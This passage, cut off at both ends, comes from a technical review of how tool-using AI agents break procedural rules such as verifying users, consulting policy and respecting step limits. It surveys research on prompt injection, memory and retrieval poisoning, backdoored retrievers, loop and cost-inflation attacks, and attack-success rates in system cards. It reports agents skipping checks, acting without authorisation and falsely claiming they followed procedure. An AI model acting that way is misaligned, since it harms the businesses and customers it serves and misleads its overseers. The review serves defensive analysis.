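In the conversations printed in the TACT-Bench paper, the attacker is usually the account's real owner and would pass the shop's identity check. An older study, *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (Nakash, Kour and colleagues, 2025), comes closest to testing Rule 1 itself. Its attack system, CRAFT, has access to the policy. For 30 retail tasks adapted from τ-bench, the researchers added a rule that the agent must authenticate the user before sensitive actions, gave the agent a tool for doing so, and counted the runs in which it acted without authenticating the user.

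The five agent models, all from the GPT-4o era and since superseded, broke this rule in 2.5% (GPT-4o) to 31.7% (Qwen2.5-70B) of single attempts. Within four attempts, the attacker succeeded at least once on 6.7% to 46.7% of tasks. A simulated customer who made the same requests without planning an attack got past the rule in 0% to 18.3% of attempts, so some of these models skipped authentication even without much pressure.

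Nakash and colleagues also tried stronger wording. They told the model that the policy outranks the user, and marked the policy text off with special tags, but this did not reliably stop the violations. Repeating the relevant parts of the policy before each reply helped more. Even so, averaged over the five models, the attacker still succeeded within four attempts on more than 80% of the tasks in that comparison. (The rates there are higher than for the authentication rule because the attacks mostly concerned who is entitled to what, for example whether a passenger could cancel a cheap ticket.)

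### Hostile text in memory

Hostile data that reaches an agent's long-term memory can affect a later run. In *From Storage to Steering* (March 2026), Xu, Zhu and colleagues built a test framework called MemFlow to measure this. They tested GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with two libraries for building agents, LangChain and LlamaIndex, and selected 36 real tools from each library.

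In each trial, attacker-influenced text first enters the agent's memory through an ordinary interaction. The researchers then clear the conversation, keep the memory, and give the agent a normal task, so any change in behaviour must come from the memory. They also run the same tasks with either an empty memory or a harmless stored instruction.

The test of order measured whether agents followed a required sequence of steps. In the paper's example, the agent must run a risk check, verify the user, make the payment, and then write a log entry. With hostile text in memory, the agents broke the required order in 52.8% to 69.4% of trials, compared with none in either control condition. In the printed example, the agent made the payment without any of the other three steps.

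Xu and colleagues also measured how often stored text made the agent use a tool marked as risky when a safe one could do the same job. This was much easier to bring about, and it is the only effect on which they tested mitigations:

| Model and library | Required order broken | Risky tool chosen | Risky tool, separate memory stores | Risky tool, separate stores and priority instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
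| GPT-5 mini, LangChain | 69.4% | 100% | 88.9% | 8.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, LangChain | 61.1% | 97.2% | 50.0% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, LangChain | 63.9% | 100% | 100% | 63.9% |
| GPT-5 mini, LlamaIndex | 63.9% | 97.2% | 94.4% | 5.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, LlamaIndex | 52.8% | 100% | 94.4% | 58.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, LlamaIndex | 66.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The first mitigation keeps the developer's rules and the user's preferences in separate memory stores, which did little by itself in most cases. The second adds an instruction that the developer's rules take priority. It worked well for GPT-5 mini but not at all for Gemini 2.5 Flash on LlamaIndex, and its effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5 depended heavily on the library. Such variation is expected from a measure that acts only on p. When the instruction failed, the model usually had both the rule and the conflicting preference in its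 context and followed the preference.

Summarising conversations before storing them reduced the share of trials in which the hostile instruction reached memory to between 61% and 64%. Whenever the instruction did reach memory, the agent chose the risky tool. Adding 100 harmless records to the memory hardly made a difference.

The effect on tool choice also persisted. It carried over to unrelated kinds of task in 97.2% to 100% of trials, and it remained in every trial after more than 30 rounds with no further action by the attacker. When a user explicitly told the agent to use the safe tools, it later went back to the risky ones because the stored instruction was still in memory. Xu and colleagues did not repeat these experiments for the order of steps. A broken order may well persist too, since it has the same source, but the effect on order was weaker to begin with, at 53% to 69%.

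### What the two designs establish about order

MemFlow gives the clearer evidence that hostile text can change the order of steps. It compares each trace with a known correct sequence, and its control conditions rule out that the agents were just bad at following the sequence. TACT-Bench does not measure order directly, but its agents had a written policy that forbade the action outright. The standard MemFlow prompt allowed the agent to depart from its defaults if it believed the user had a strong long-term preference, so an agent that skipped a check because of a stored preference was arguably doing what its developer had told it to do. Xu and colleagues removed one sentence that gave stored preferences priority and found little change, but they tested this only for tool choice, and the base prompt still included an instruction to follow those preferences.

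The MemFlow rates also include violations other than premature actions. Any missing or misplaced step counts, so a payment with all its checks but no log entry would be a violation, even though it breaks a required-step rule rather than an order rule. The paper does not report how often the agent paid before verifying the user, which is the figure the shop would want.

Neither study can be used to predict how often these failures would occur in a real business. All the customers, accounts and databases are artificial, and TACT-Bench covers a single retail setting. Its average failure rate is 39.3%, with a 95% interval of 24.3% to 54.8% after allowing for the small number of distinct attacks. The MemFlow percentages are consistent with 36 trials for each combination of model and library. If so, 52.8% is 19 trials and 69.4% is 25, and 36 trials are too few to rank the models. Both tests also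 use tools that execute whatever the model requests. A shop whose `get_order` tool checks for a verification record would not see these failures for that rule, whatever its model did.

The age of the models matters most for MemFlow, whose three main models date from 2025 and include two small, cheap ones. MemFlow also tested a newer open-weight model, Qwen 3.5, which broke the required order in 30.6% of trials, about half the rate of the others. TACT-Bench used models that were current in mid-2026, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released stronger ones since. Those may well do better, since Claude Opus 4.8 made forbidden calls in only 6% of attacks, against 21% to 23% for the three open-weight models. But a hostile user can start a new conversation after each refusal. When Asif and colleagues repeated their tests on GPT-5.6 Sol, their safest model, the share of attack scenarios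 that succeeded at least once rose from 3% with one run to 8% with five.

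## Skipped retrieval and runs that do not end

An agent can verify every customer and still break the shop's other two rules. It breaks Rule 2 if it states refund terms without having searched the policy, and Rule 3 if it is still searching at step 21. Both failures come from the model choosing at every step whether to continue or stop. It stops gathering information too early in the first case and too late in the second.

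### How an agent decides to search or answer

Retrieval means finding relevant text in a collection of documents and adding it to the context. In the simplest systems, code searches once before the model writes anything, so the model cannot skip the search. An agent with a search tool decides for itself whether to search. In *SoK*, a survey of such agents, Mishra, Niroula and colleagues (2026) describe each step as a random draw from four kinds of action: search, reason, use another tool, or stop and answer. Their description does not require the agent to search before it answers. If the agent never chooses to stop, the run ends at a maximum number of steps.

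If an agent stopped with the same probability s at every step, a run would last 1/s steps on average and would exceed 20 steps with probability (1 − s)^20. Lowering s from 0.1 to 0.01 would raise the average from 10 steps to 100, and the probability of exceeding 20 steps from 12% to 82%. In a real agent, s changes with the context, so any text that gets into the context can raise or lower it.

When nobody interferes, models often make sensible decisions about when to search. *Adaptive Retrieval helps Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) let a model decide when to search while it solved maths problems, which raised its score by 1.1 percentage points on one set of problems and 6.4 on another. The model searched more on harder problems and was most accurate when it did not search. The paper interprets this as a sign that the model can tell what it knows, though part of the effect must be that easy problems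 don't need a search. *PAIRS* (2025), a system that retrieves only for some questions, shows a similar pattern. The model did well on the questions it answered directly, and did well on those same questions when it had to search first.

This does little to help the shop, because its refund terms are not general knowledge. A model that has seen thousands of return policies in training can easily produce a plausible 30-day limit. *PAIRS* also notes that models are less reliable when they recall numbers, dates and counts from training, and refund terms consist largely of these.

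### Skipped lookups without an attacker

Agents rarely skip a lookup if the instruction is explicit and the task is short. In *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), agents were told to consult a policy tool, which was their only source for a company procedure they had to follow. They did so in 179 of 180 trials across two scenarios, according to the recorded tool calls.

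Agents do much worse on longer tasks with longer rulebooks. *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 65 office tasks, each governed by a company handbook of 20 to 124 pages. A run passed only if it met every criterion for its task, with an average of about 13 criteria per task. In July 2026 the best of 30 model configurations, Claude Fable 5 with maximum reasoning, passed 36.2% of its runs.

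Panavas and colleagues also read through failed runs and found some in which the agent skipped a required check and acted as if the check had passed. In one task, a pharmacy could ask an insurer for approval only if the patient's lab results were less than six months old. The results on file were one day too old, and the date was in the file name. Gemini 3.5 Flash sent the request without opening the file, then reported that it had strictly followed procedure.

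Other agents made the lookup but acted against the result. A handbook allowed dismissals only with written authorisation from one of two named people. GPT-5.5 searched for the authorisation, noted that there was none, and processed the dismissal anyway because an executive had asked for it by email. Requiring the agent to open the relevant record before acting would have stopped Gemini but not GPT-5.5.

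The scores don't show how common each failure is, because the criteria check the final state of files, mailboxes and calendars, not the trace. *PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) makes a related distinction between forbidden actions and omitted steps, such as identification or confirmation. It argues that checking one action at a time does not guide an agent through a procedure, and adds a verifier, also a language model, that tracks the procedure and tells the agent how to proceed. With GPT-5.4, the share of τ²-bench tasks that the agent completed in all four attempts rose from 42% to 62%. The gain was largest in telecom support (19% to 61%), where the policy most resembles a fixed sequence of steps. This is consistent with omitted steps causing many failures, although the scores do not separate them from forbidden actions.

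### Can an attacker make an agent skip a search?

Few studies measure skipped retrieval directly. Researchers could do so simply by running the same tasks with and without hostile text and counting the runs in which the agent skips a lookup that it makes when the text is absent. Most published attack studies instead report outcomes such as wrong answers, forbidden actions or failed tasks.

*SOPBench* comes closest. Its first version, *AgentOrca* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025), has 663 tasks in settings such as banking and health care. In each, a user asks for a service that the agent may provide only after certain checks. A graph records which checks must come before which service, and software compares the trace with the graph. An agent that skips a check therefore fails, even if it correctly guesses that the customer is eligible. To pass, an agent must also make the right decision and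 leave the database in the right state. Across all tasks, the most common type of error was departing from the required routine.

In the main experiments, the user sends only one request. For some of the health-care tasks, Li and colleagues also had GPT-4o play a user who keeps trying to persuade the agent to do something unauthorised. The pass rate fell from 82% to 53% for GPT-4o, from 51% to 26% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and from 28% to 17% for GPT-4o mini.

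Pressure from a user clearly makes these agents follow procedures less well, but the pass rates do not measure how often agents skip checks, because an agent also fails if it makes the check and then gives in. The sample is also small (the percentages are consistent with about 82 tasks), and all three models date from 2024. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, passed 92% of the health-care tasks when the user did not argue, so later models may well skip fewer checks by default. That result does not show how later models respond to a persistent user.

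The evidence on hostile data is even less direct. Hostile text in memory often led the MemFlow agents to break a required sequence, but those failures include steps done in the wrong order as well as skipped steps. *MemoryGraft* (2025) describes a mechanism that could contribute to such results. Some agents save a record of how they completed each successful task and later imitate the procedures recorded for similar tasks. They treat these records as trustworthy, so an attacker who plants one can change the steps they take.

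### Searches that return poisoned text

An agent that does search can still give the attacker's answer. *KidnapRAG* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on questions that require several searches. The attacker could question the agent, see the reasoning steps and search queries it displayed, and publish documents that the search tool might return, but had no access to the model, its instructions or the search software. On HotpotQA, a widely used set of these questions, an agent based on Llama 3.3 70B answered correctly 75% of the time without the attack. Under attack, it gave the correct answer 20% of the time and the attacker's chosen answer 64% of the time. Of the four agents, the least affected on HotpotQA used a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and its accuracy fell from 68% to 46%.

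Simpler attacks with the same number of documents mostly failed. Repeated searching offers some protection because an agent can disregard one odd result and look elsewhere. The successful attack redirected the later searches too. All the models were open-weight and dated from 2024 and early 2025. The researchers also assumed that the search tool had already indexed the hostile documents, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often this would happen on the open web.

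For the shop, the difference between a skipped search and a poisoned one determines which defence can help. A monitor can hold back a reply about refund terms until the agent has searched, which deals with the skip. It would not have stopped the runs in *KidnapRAG*, because the agents searched before they answered. To prevent those, the shop has to control who can edit the documents that `search_policy` returns. (An agent may also replace a lookup with an identifier it has made up, which a check on the order of steps can miss.)

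Compromised search software can make an agent fail even when the documents are genuine. *Backdoor in the Loop* (Xu, Hua and Xiao, 2026) studied retrievers, the models that rank documents for a query, after a malicious supplier had altered them. Such a supplier is a stronger attacker than the one behind ordinary hostile data. On ordinary questions, the altered retrievers changed the quality of the agent's answers by at most 1.92 points out of 100. When the hidden behaviour was active, they left out useful documents, and answer quality fell by 18.8 to 30.9 points. Another variant selected documents that encouraged the agent to keep searching, so a bad search result can also cause the opposite failure, in which the agent stops too late.

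### Loops, useless work and long tasks

A high step count alone does not show that something has gone wrong. The agent may be stuck, it may be wasting effort on the way to a correct result, or the task may just be long.

| Kind of run | Example in the shop | Does the agent finish the task? | Effect of a step limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| True loop | The agent sends the same policy search again and again | No | Ends a run that would have achieved nothing |
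| Useless work | The agent reads page after page of irrelevant text, then pays the correct refund | Often | Limits the number of steps but not the cost of each |
| Long useful run | The agent checks each of a customer's 30 orders | Yes, if it has enough steps | May stop the run before the task is done |

Research on induced loops goes back to *Breaking Agents* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2024). The researchers ran 144 test cases in an emulator that used a second language model to imitate more than 300 tools. Their main attack put hostile text in the user's request to make the agent repeat an action until it reached its iteration limit. The share of failed tasks rose from 15.3% to 59.4% with GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 9.1% to 32.1% with GPT-4, and from 10.5% to 88.1% with Claude 2.

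These figures are the shares of runs in which the agent itself concluded at the end that it had not completed the task, for whatever reason, not the shares that reached the limit. Zhang, Tan and colleagues inspected a random sample and found few misjudgements, but the figures still mix loops with other breakdowns. Some failures would have occurred without an attack, since agents of that period often got stuck by themselves.

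They also built two working agents, one for email and one for data files. Hostile text in the user's request made the agents fail in 90% and 85% of tests respectively. The same kind of attack succeeded in 20% of tests when the text arrived in an email and in none when it was in a data file. In these tests, hostile text induced loops far more often when it came from the user than when it came from the data. All the models are long out of date, and later studies have mostly measured runs that succeed but use far more resources than they should.

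*Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, January 2026) tested what happens when the attacker controls a tool server, including the text that describes the tool. The server eventually returned the correct result, but only after the agent had produced much unnecessary text. With Llama 3.3 70B on one set of queries, average output per query rose about 315-fold, from 260 tokens to 81,830. The increases ranged from 66-fold to 658-fold, with the largest for Mistral Large.

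Of the attacked Llama runs, 96.2% were both costly and correct, compared with an ordinary success rate of 98.1%. For the other five models, the costly-and-correct share was between 76% and 92%. A benchmark that grades only the final answer would show almost no effect from the attack on Llama. Monitors that read the whole run and looked for unsafe behaviour flagged less than 3% of cases, which is understandable because nothing in the text was offensive or dangerous. To detect such runs, a test has to report tokens, time or money for each run alongside the success rate. It should also include the costliest runs, because an average can hide a few extreme ones.

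Such a run can also slow other customers' work. Zhou and colleagues found that benign tasks ran at about half their normal speed when they shared hardware with runs of this kind.

The attacked runs were short when measured in steps. The researchers gave a comparison attack six tool calls to match the budget of their own, and the model could produce up to 16,384 tokens each time. Six calls of that size total 98,304 tokens, yet the shop's limit of 20 steps would probably not have interrupted these runs. The experiments used a simulated agent and simple tasks that each needed one tool, so the multipliers may not carry over to a real business. The models date from 2024 and 2025 and are no longer current.

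### What it costs to resend the context

*Beyond Max Tokens* mainly counts what the model writes, but the provider also charges for what it reads. At every step the model has to process the whole context again, including all the earlier results. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, give a formula for this. Suppose the first prompt contains P tokens and every step adds T more. The model then reads P tokens in the first call, P + T in the second and P + 2T in the third. Over N calls, the total is

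N × P + T × N(N − 1)/2

The second term grows with the square of N, so a run that is twice as long costs more than twice as much. For the shop, we assume a first prompt of 3,000 tokens and a price of $2 per million input tokens, and we leave out the cost of the model's output.

| Run | Steps | Tokens added per step | Total input tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The kettle refund | 6 | 500 | 25,500 | $0.05 |
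| A longer honest run | 20 | 500 | 155,000 | $0.31 |
| A run with inflated tool results | 20 | 5,000 | 1,010,000 | $2.02 |
| A run without a step limit | 200 | 500 | 10,550,000 | $21.10 |

Going from 20 steps to 200 multiplies the cost by 68. The run with inflated tool results follows Rule 3 and still costs about 40 times as much as the kettle refund. Many providers charge less for recently processed text, which lowers the price per token but doesn't change how the total number of tokens grows.

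Zhang, Xia and colleagues measured such costs by letting an attacker control what an already approved remote tool returns. In one of their six attack types, the tool descriptions also changed. The 69 attacked sessions for which they could calculate a price cost $0.82 on average and $3.40 at most. Nine sessions without an attack averaged about one cent, and none cost more than 2.5 cents.

This comparison exaggerates the effect of the hostile text, because the honest sessions had a different task. When the researchers held the number of turns at four in both conditions, two types of attack raised the cost by only 19% to 31%, and a third hardly raised it. Most of the difference therefore seems to come from how long the run lasts, which again depends on the model's decision to stop. On Llama 3.3 70B, for instance, all nine runs under the most direct attack ended within two turns, while attacks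 that kept the agent going longer led to much higher total costs.

The paper's headline ratio of 14,293 between total input and the first call's input also needs careful interpretation, because the ratio rises in any long run that starts from a short prompt, even without an attack. The main experiments also used older models, such as GPT-4o and Mistral Large. In a small check with GPT-5.5, each tool result contained about 400 unnecessary tokens, and the next three calls had 404, 812 and 1,214 excess tokens, as the formula predicts. Every session finished the task after the expected three pages, so the check confirms that a newer agent resends the text but not that it runs for longer.

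Zhang, Xia and colleagues also cite *Clawdrain*, a 2026 study that tested an agent in a set-up close to real use and found a six- to sevenfold increase in tokens. This figure may be a better guide to what a company would see than the multipliers in the hundreds.

### Limits on steps, time and spending

A step limit ends a true loop whatever caused it, so the shop's third rule is written as a safety property. The right limit is hard to choose. Completed runs in *HANDBOOK.md* averaged about 30 tool calls, so the shop's limit of 20 would have cut off many legitimate runs of that kind. Panavas and colleagues allowed 200 calls. In one of the settings they tested, Zhang, Xia and colleagues allowed five consecutive turns with tool calls. That limit interrupted all 60 of their legitimate workflows at the sixth turn, because the workflows needed 8 to 12 steps.

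They then made this limit depend on how fast the context was growing. The new limit no longer interrupted any of the 60 workflows, and together with their other limits it still stopped all 41 recorded attacks. Both results are probably better than the shop should expect, because the researchers had used the same 60 workflows to design the new limit and recorded attacks cannot adapt to it.

A spending limit can stop short, expensive runs that a step limit lets through, but it doesn't prevent waste below the limit. Zhou and colleagues tried caps on tokens and tool calls, and the attack still succeeded in most cases by using as much of the allowance as it could. A spending cap sets only an approximate maximum for the bill, because software that adds up the cost after each call can't recover the money spent on the call that exceeds the cap. In one test in *Persistent Billable State*, a run with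 a $0.10 limit cost $0.105.

Spending limits can also cut off legitimate work. With a fixed budget of $0.10, an agent completed 13 of 24 long workflows. The limit interrupted nine others, each after nine of ten verified milestones. Under a second scheme, software released up to $0.16 once it had confirmed that the agent was making progress, and the agent completed 22. The larger budget alone might explain the improvement, as Zhang, Xia and colleagues acknowledge. But a scheme of this kind has to take its evidence of progress from software, because an agent that hostile text has drawn into useless work may well report that it is nearly finished.

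Runs also need time limits, because a tool that never responds produces no further steps or tokens and so would never trigger the limits on those. *HANDBOOK.md* limited each tool call to 300 seconds and each run to an hour.

The shop could also make each step cheaper by resending a shorter history. In one set of tests by Zhang, Xia and colleagues, keeping every earlier tool result in full cost 21% to 36% more than deleting or summarising them. Deleting them is a poor solution because agents then completed only 2 of 12 tasks that depended on earlier results, compared with 10 or 11 of 12 when software replaced the results with short summaries of the facts.

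Any limit that ends a run early leaves someone without a result. The shop loses nothing by ending a conversation that a hostile user has prolonged. But if hostile data has prolonged an honest customer's conversation, the limit protects the shop's budget while the customer goes without the refund, which may be what the attacker wanted. The company that runs the agent has to make this trade-off itself, because the tools it connects are unlikely to have suitable limits. When Zhang, Xia and colleagues audited the code of 95 public tool servers and related software, they found limits on size, growth, number of calls or cost in 17 of them, and only one of those limited cost.

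## Why sampled planning undermines guarantees

The failure rates in the two previous sections run from almost zero to 100%, and they depend on the attack as much as on the model. A developer whose own tests show a rate near zero may be tempted to treat it as a guarantee. The argument against doing so has four premises:

1. The agent samples its next step from a distribution that depends on the whole context.
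2. An attacker writes part of that context.
3. Forbidden steps keep some probability unless something removes them.
4. The attacker can choose what to write, and can try again after a failure.

If these are true, good test results do not bound what an attacker can achieve.

The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* lists the randomness of language models among the reasons why classical verification methods fit agents badly. But randomness alone doesn't rule out a guarantee. The sorting algorithm quicksort often splits its list at a random element, and programmers can still prove that it always returns a sorted list, because every possible choice leads to one. Sampling is a problem for the shop only because some of the options the model can sample are forbidden.

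### From positive probability to a likely violation

The first two premises follow from the agent loop. The third comes from how a model produces tokens. It gives every token i in its vocabulary a score z_i, and software turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the temperature, and a higher T spreads the probability more evenly across tokens. The exponential of a finite number is always positive, so every token has a positive probability. The probability of a tool call is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a premature `get_order` call also has a positive probability in any context.

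That chance may be negligible. If a call took ten tokens, each with a probability of one in a million, the call would have a probability of 10^-60, and in practice no agent would ever make it. Premise 3 is therefore weak without premise 4. An attacker can look for text that makes the call more probable than it would be in an ordinary conversation.

After reading the attacker's text x, the agent breaks Rule 1 with probability v(x). Tests estimate the average of v over inputs that the testers chose, while the attacker wants an input for which v is high. If one input in 10,000 makes the agent open the order every time and the others never do, the average is 0.01% and the maximum is 100%. Testers can't find the maximum by trying every input, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^500 different texts of 100 tokens.

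### Temperature zero and truncated sampling

At temperature zero, the software always takes the token with the highest score, which removes the random draw in premise 1. This gives the developer repeatability at most, meaning that the same context leads to the same step. An attacker can still change the context, which can change the token with the highest score. Xu and colleagues ran their main MemFlow tests at temperature zero, and hostile memory broke the required order in more than half of the trials. Repeatability can even help an attacker, since a text that has worked once will work again in the same context.

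Models that run on a provider's servers often give different outputs for the same prompt, even at temperature zero. Computers round when they add, so the order of the additions can affect the result. In double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 is slightly larger than 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3). Providers batch many customers' requests, and the batching can change the order of the additions inside the model. If two tokens have nearly equal scores, a rounding difference can determine which one is chosen, and everything after that token may then differ.

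Truncated sampling is a better objection, because it challenges premise 3. Many systems discard unlikely tokens before sampling, for instance by keeping only the most likely ones that together make up 95% of the probability. A discarded token has a probability of exactly zero. However, the software chooses which tokens to discard at each step, using scores that the attacker can influence. Suppose that in an ordinary conversation the model would start with `verify_user` 97% of the time and with `get_order` 2% of the time. Truncation then removes the forbidden call, `get_order`, but keeps it if hostile text raises its probability to 30%.

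Premise 3 does not hold when masking is used. In masking, software outside the model applies a fixed rule that sets the probability of certain tokens to zero, whatever their scores. The argument therefore applies only to agents without masking or a similar mechanism to remove forbidden steps.

### What clean tests support

Suppose the shop runs n independent tests and sees no violation. If the true violation rate were p, the probability of this result would be (1 − p)^n. For p = 0.1%, that probability falls below 5% at n = 2,995. About 3,000 tests without a violation therefore support a rate under 0.1% with 95% confidence, for inputs like those tested. If one test shows a violation, the shop needs about 4,700 tests in total to support the same claim.

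An attacker who makes k independent tries, each with probability p, succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k.

| Rate per try | Clean tests needed to support it | Attacker's chance in 100 tries | In 1,000 tries | In 3,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 9.5% | 63% | 95% |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 26% |
| 0.0001% | 3 million | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

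The two calculations use the same expression. After 3,000 clean tests, the shop still cannot rule out an attack success rate just under 0.1%, at which an attacker with 3,000 tries would almost certainly succeed. To keep that attacker's chance below 5%, the rate would have to be under 0.0017%. Supporting such a rate takes about 175,000 clean tests, or 58 for each of the attacker's tries.

The shop can limit tries by locking an account after five suspicious requests. An attacker with a 0.1% chance of success per try then has only a 0.5% chance per account, but with 200 accounts the attacker is back to 1,000 tries and a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Attackers can also multiply tries through hostile data. As Anthropic points out, an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes and reach every agent that summarises it.

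An attacker can also make some attempts where the shop cannot count them. Zou's *Current State of AI Agent Security* reports that 15% to 50% of attacks also work on other models. An attacker can therefore practise on another system and use only the attacks that worked there against the shop.

### When tries are not independent

The formula for k tries assumes that each try has the same chance of success, regardless of earlier results. In practice, some situations are much more vulnerable than others. Suppose 1% of shops have an agent that fails 10% of the time and the other 99% have agents that never fail. The average failure rate is again 0.1%, but an attacker who makes 100 tries against a randomly chosen shop has about a 1% chance of succeeding, compared with 9.5% for independent tries. If the shop is one of the vulnerable ones, the attacker will almost certainly succeed, and a shop can't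 tell from the average which group it is in.

Published results for two models, both now out of date, show this pattern. *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, an article on the technology news site The Decoder, gives success rates against that November 2025 model of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100. Independent attempts at 4.7% would give 38% after ten and 99% after 100. VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that attacks on a Claude Opus 4.6 agent operating a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time at the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th, whereas independent attempts would have reached practically 100%. In a coding environment, all 200 attempts on the same model failed.

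Dependence between tries can also help the attacker. An attacker who learns from each refusal may be more likely to succeed on the tenth try than on the first, in which case applying the formula to the first-try rate gives too low a figure.

Dependent tests provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. TACT-Bench, for example, tested each model with nine versions of each of 17 attacks, 153 in total. If a model had resisted all 153 and they had been independent, the result would have supported a failure rate below 2%. If the nine versions of an attack always succeed or fail together, there are only 17 independent tests, and the same result supports a rate below 16%.

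### Attack success by number of attempts

Developers publish test results for new models in system cards. Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 reports results on a benchmark from Gray Swan, a security company that holds public competitions in attacking agents. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) describes one competition in which 464 participants made over 272,000 attacks on 13 models, and no model resisted every attack. The benchmark uses 1,804 attacks that worked on several models, in 37 scenarios. The attacks arrive as hostile data and aim to cause irreversible harm, such as deleted files or unintended payments.

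The table shows how often an attacker succeeds at least once. We calculated the last column from the single-attempt rate.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts | 15 attempts if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% | 5.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% | 8.6% |

The best model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had an attack success rate of 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most others were between 24% and 53%. Only five of Fable 5.1's 7,124 runs ended in a successful attack, too few to judge whether the attempts were independent. These figures are from September, and a newer version of Fable followed on 9 November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

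Changing the attacks can change the result considerably. When Opus 5 came out, The Decoder reported a rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark. The September card gives 4.8% for the same model, with nine scenarios and 670 attacks that were not in earlier reports. (Gray Swan had also changed how it ran the tests, so the new attacks may not account for the whole rise.)

The clearest evidence comes from two versions of Shade, Gray Swan's automated tool for attacking coding agents. Shade is trained against earlier Claude models, then makes 200 attempts against newer ones in each of 40 scenarios. Both versions were trained on those same 40 scenarios, but the second was trained for longer and on more varied attacks. The results below are for models with extended reasoning and without extra safeguards.

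| Model | First version: attempts that succeeded | Scenarios with a success | Second version: attempts that succeeded | Scenarios with a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 31 of 40 | 86.87% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 90.93% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 19.47% | 36 of 40 |

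A developer who had tested Opus 5 only with the first version would have measured an attack success rate of 2.68% over 8,000 attempts. That estimate is statistically precise, but a better attacker succeeded 34 times as often in the same scenarios. The first results also show that the attempts were strongly dependent on each other, because independent attempts with a 2.68% success rate would have broken practically all 40 scenarios, and 13 held.

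Anthropic describes the second test as a stress test, and says that real attackers usually know the target system less well and risk detection if they keep trying. That is a fair reason not to read 91% as a forecast, but a guarantee has to cover well-prepared attackers too.

When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5.1, for instance because it resembles a cyberattack, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. All of the second attacker's successes against Fable 5.1 came through Opus 4.8, and none came in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. If these requests were independent tests, they would support a success rate below about 0.11%. But they came from at most 40 scenarios, and if requests in the same scenario succeed or fail together, they support only a rate below about 7%. They were also not a random sample, because the classifier had already removed some requests.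 The success rate against the whole service, which is what a customer gets, was 57%.

Extra classifiers that inspect tool results before the model acts on them brought this down to 13% of attempts, though the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 scenarios. In Anthropic's browser test, which used these classifiers and another that blocks dangerous tool calls, all 1,100 attempts on Fable 5.1 failed. There were ten attempts in each of 110 environments, so the results support a success rate below 0.27% if all the attempts were independent, and below 2.7% if only the environments were. The attackers had prepared these attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, and did not adapt them to Fable 5.1.

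OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks through hostile data, up from 96.23%, averaged over queries. If each attack independently had the remaining 0.21% chance of succeeding, an attacker would have a 19% chance of at least one success in 100 tries and an 88% chance in 1,000. These chances could be much lower if the failures are concentrated in a few scenarios, which the average does not show. They could also be higher for attacks unlike those generated by GPT-Red, the automated approach OpenAI used both to train the model's resistance and to test it.

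All these figures concern planted instructions in general. None of them is the rate at which an agent skips a verification.

### Consistency over repeated runs

Even without an attacker, an agent that completes a task once may fail the next time. To measure this, Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k with τ-bench. It is the probability that an agent completes the same task in all of k independent runs, averaged over tasks. If c of n runs of a task succeed, the estimate for that task is the number of ways to choose k of the c successful runs divided by the number of ways to choose k of all n runs. For an agent that succeeds in seven of eight runs, the estimate for k = 4 is 35/70, or 50%.

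GPT-4o, now long superseded, completed 61% of the retail tasks on average but fewer than 25% of them in all eight runs. If every task had had the same 61% chance, it would have completed about 2% in all eight. The agent must therefore have been reliable on some tasks and unreliable on others. The more recent GPT-5.4 scores from Kang and colleagues also count only tasks completed in every run, with k = 4. Even with their added verifier, at least one of the four attempts failed on 38% of the tasks.

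The customers in these tests cooperate, so pass^k measures how unreliable the agent is without an attacker. OpenAI uses a related measure that suits attacks better. It tests jailbreaks, which are attempts by users to get harmful help, and counts the model as successful only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all n attempts. A developer could likewise report the share of scenarios in which the agent never broke a flow rule in n attempts. The shop would learn more from this share than from an average per attempt, but the share would still cover only the attackers in the test.

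### A theorem about rare behaviour

Could training make violations so rare that an attacker can no longer bring them about? Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved a theorem which suggests that rarity alone is not enough. They write the distribution of a model's text, before any prompt, as a mixture of a badly behaved and a well-behaved part:

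P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Every sentence has a score between −1 (very bad) and +1 (very good) for the behaviour in question. The theorem has three assumptions:

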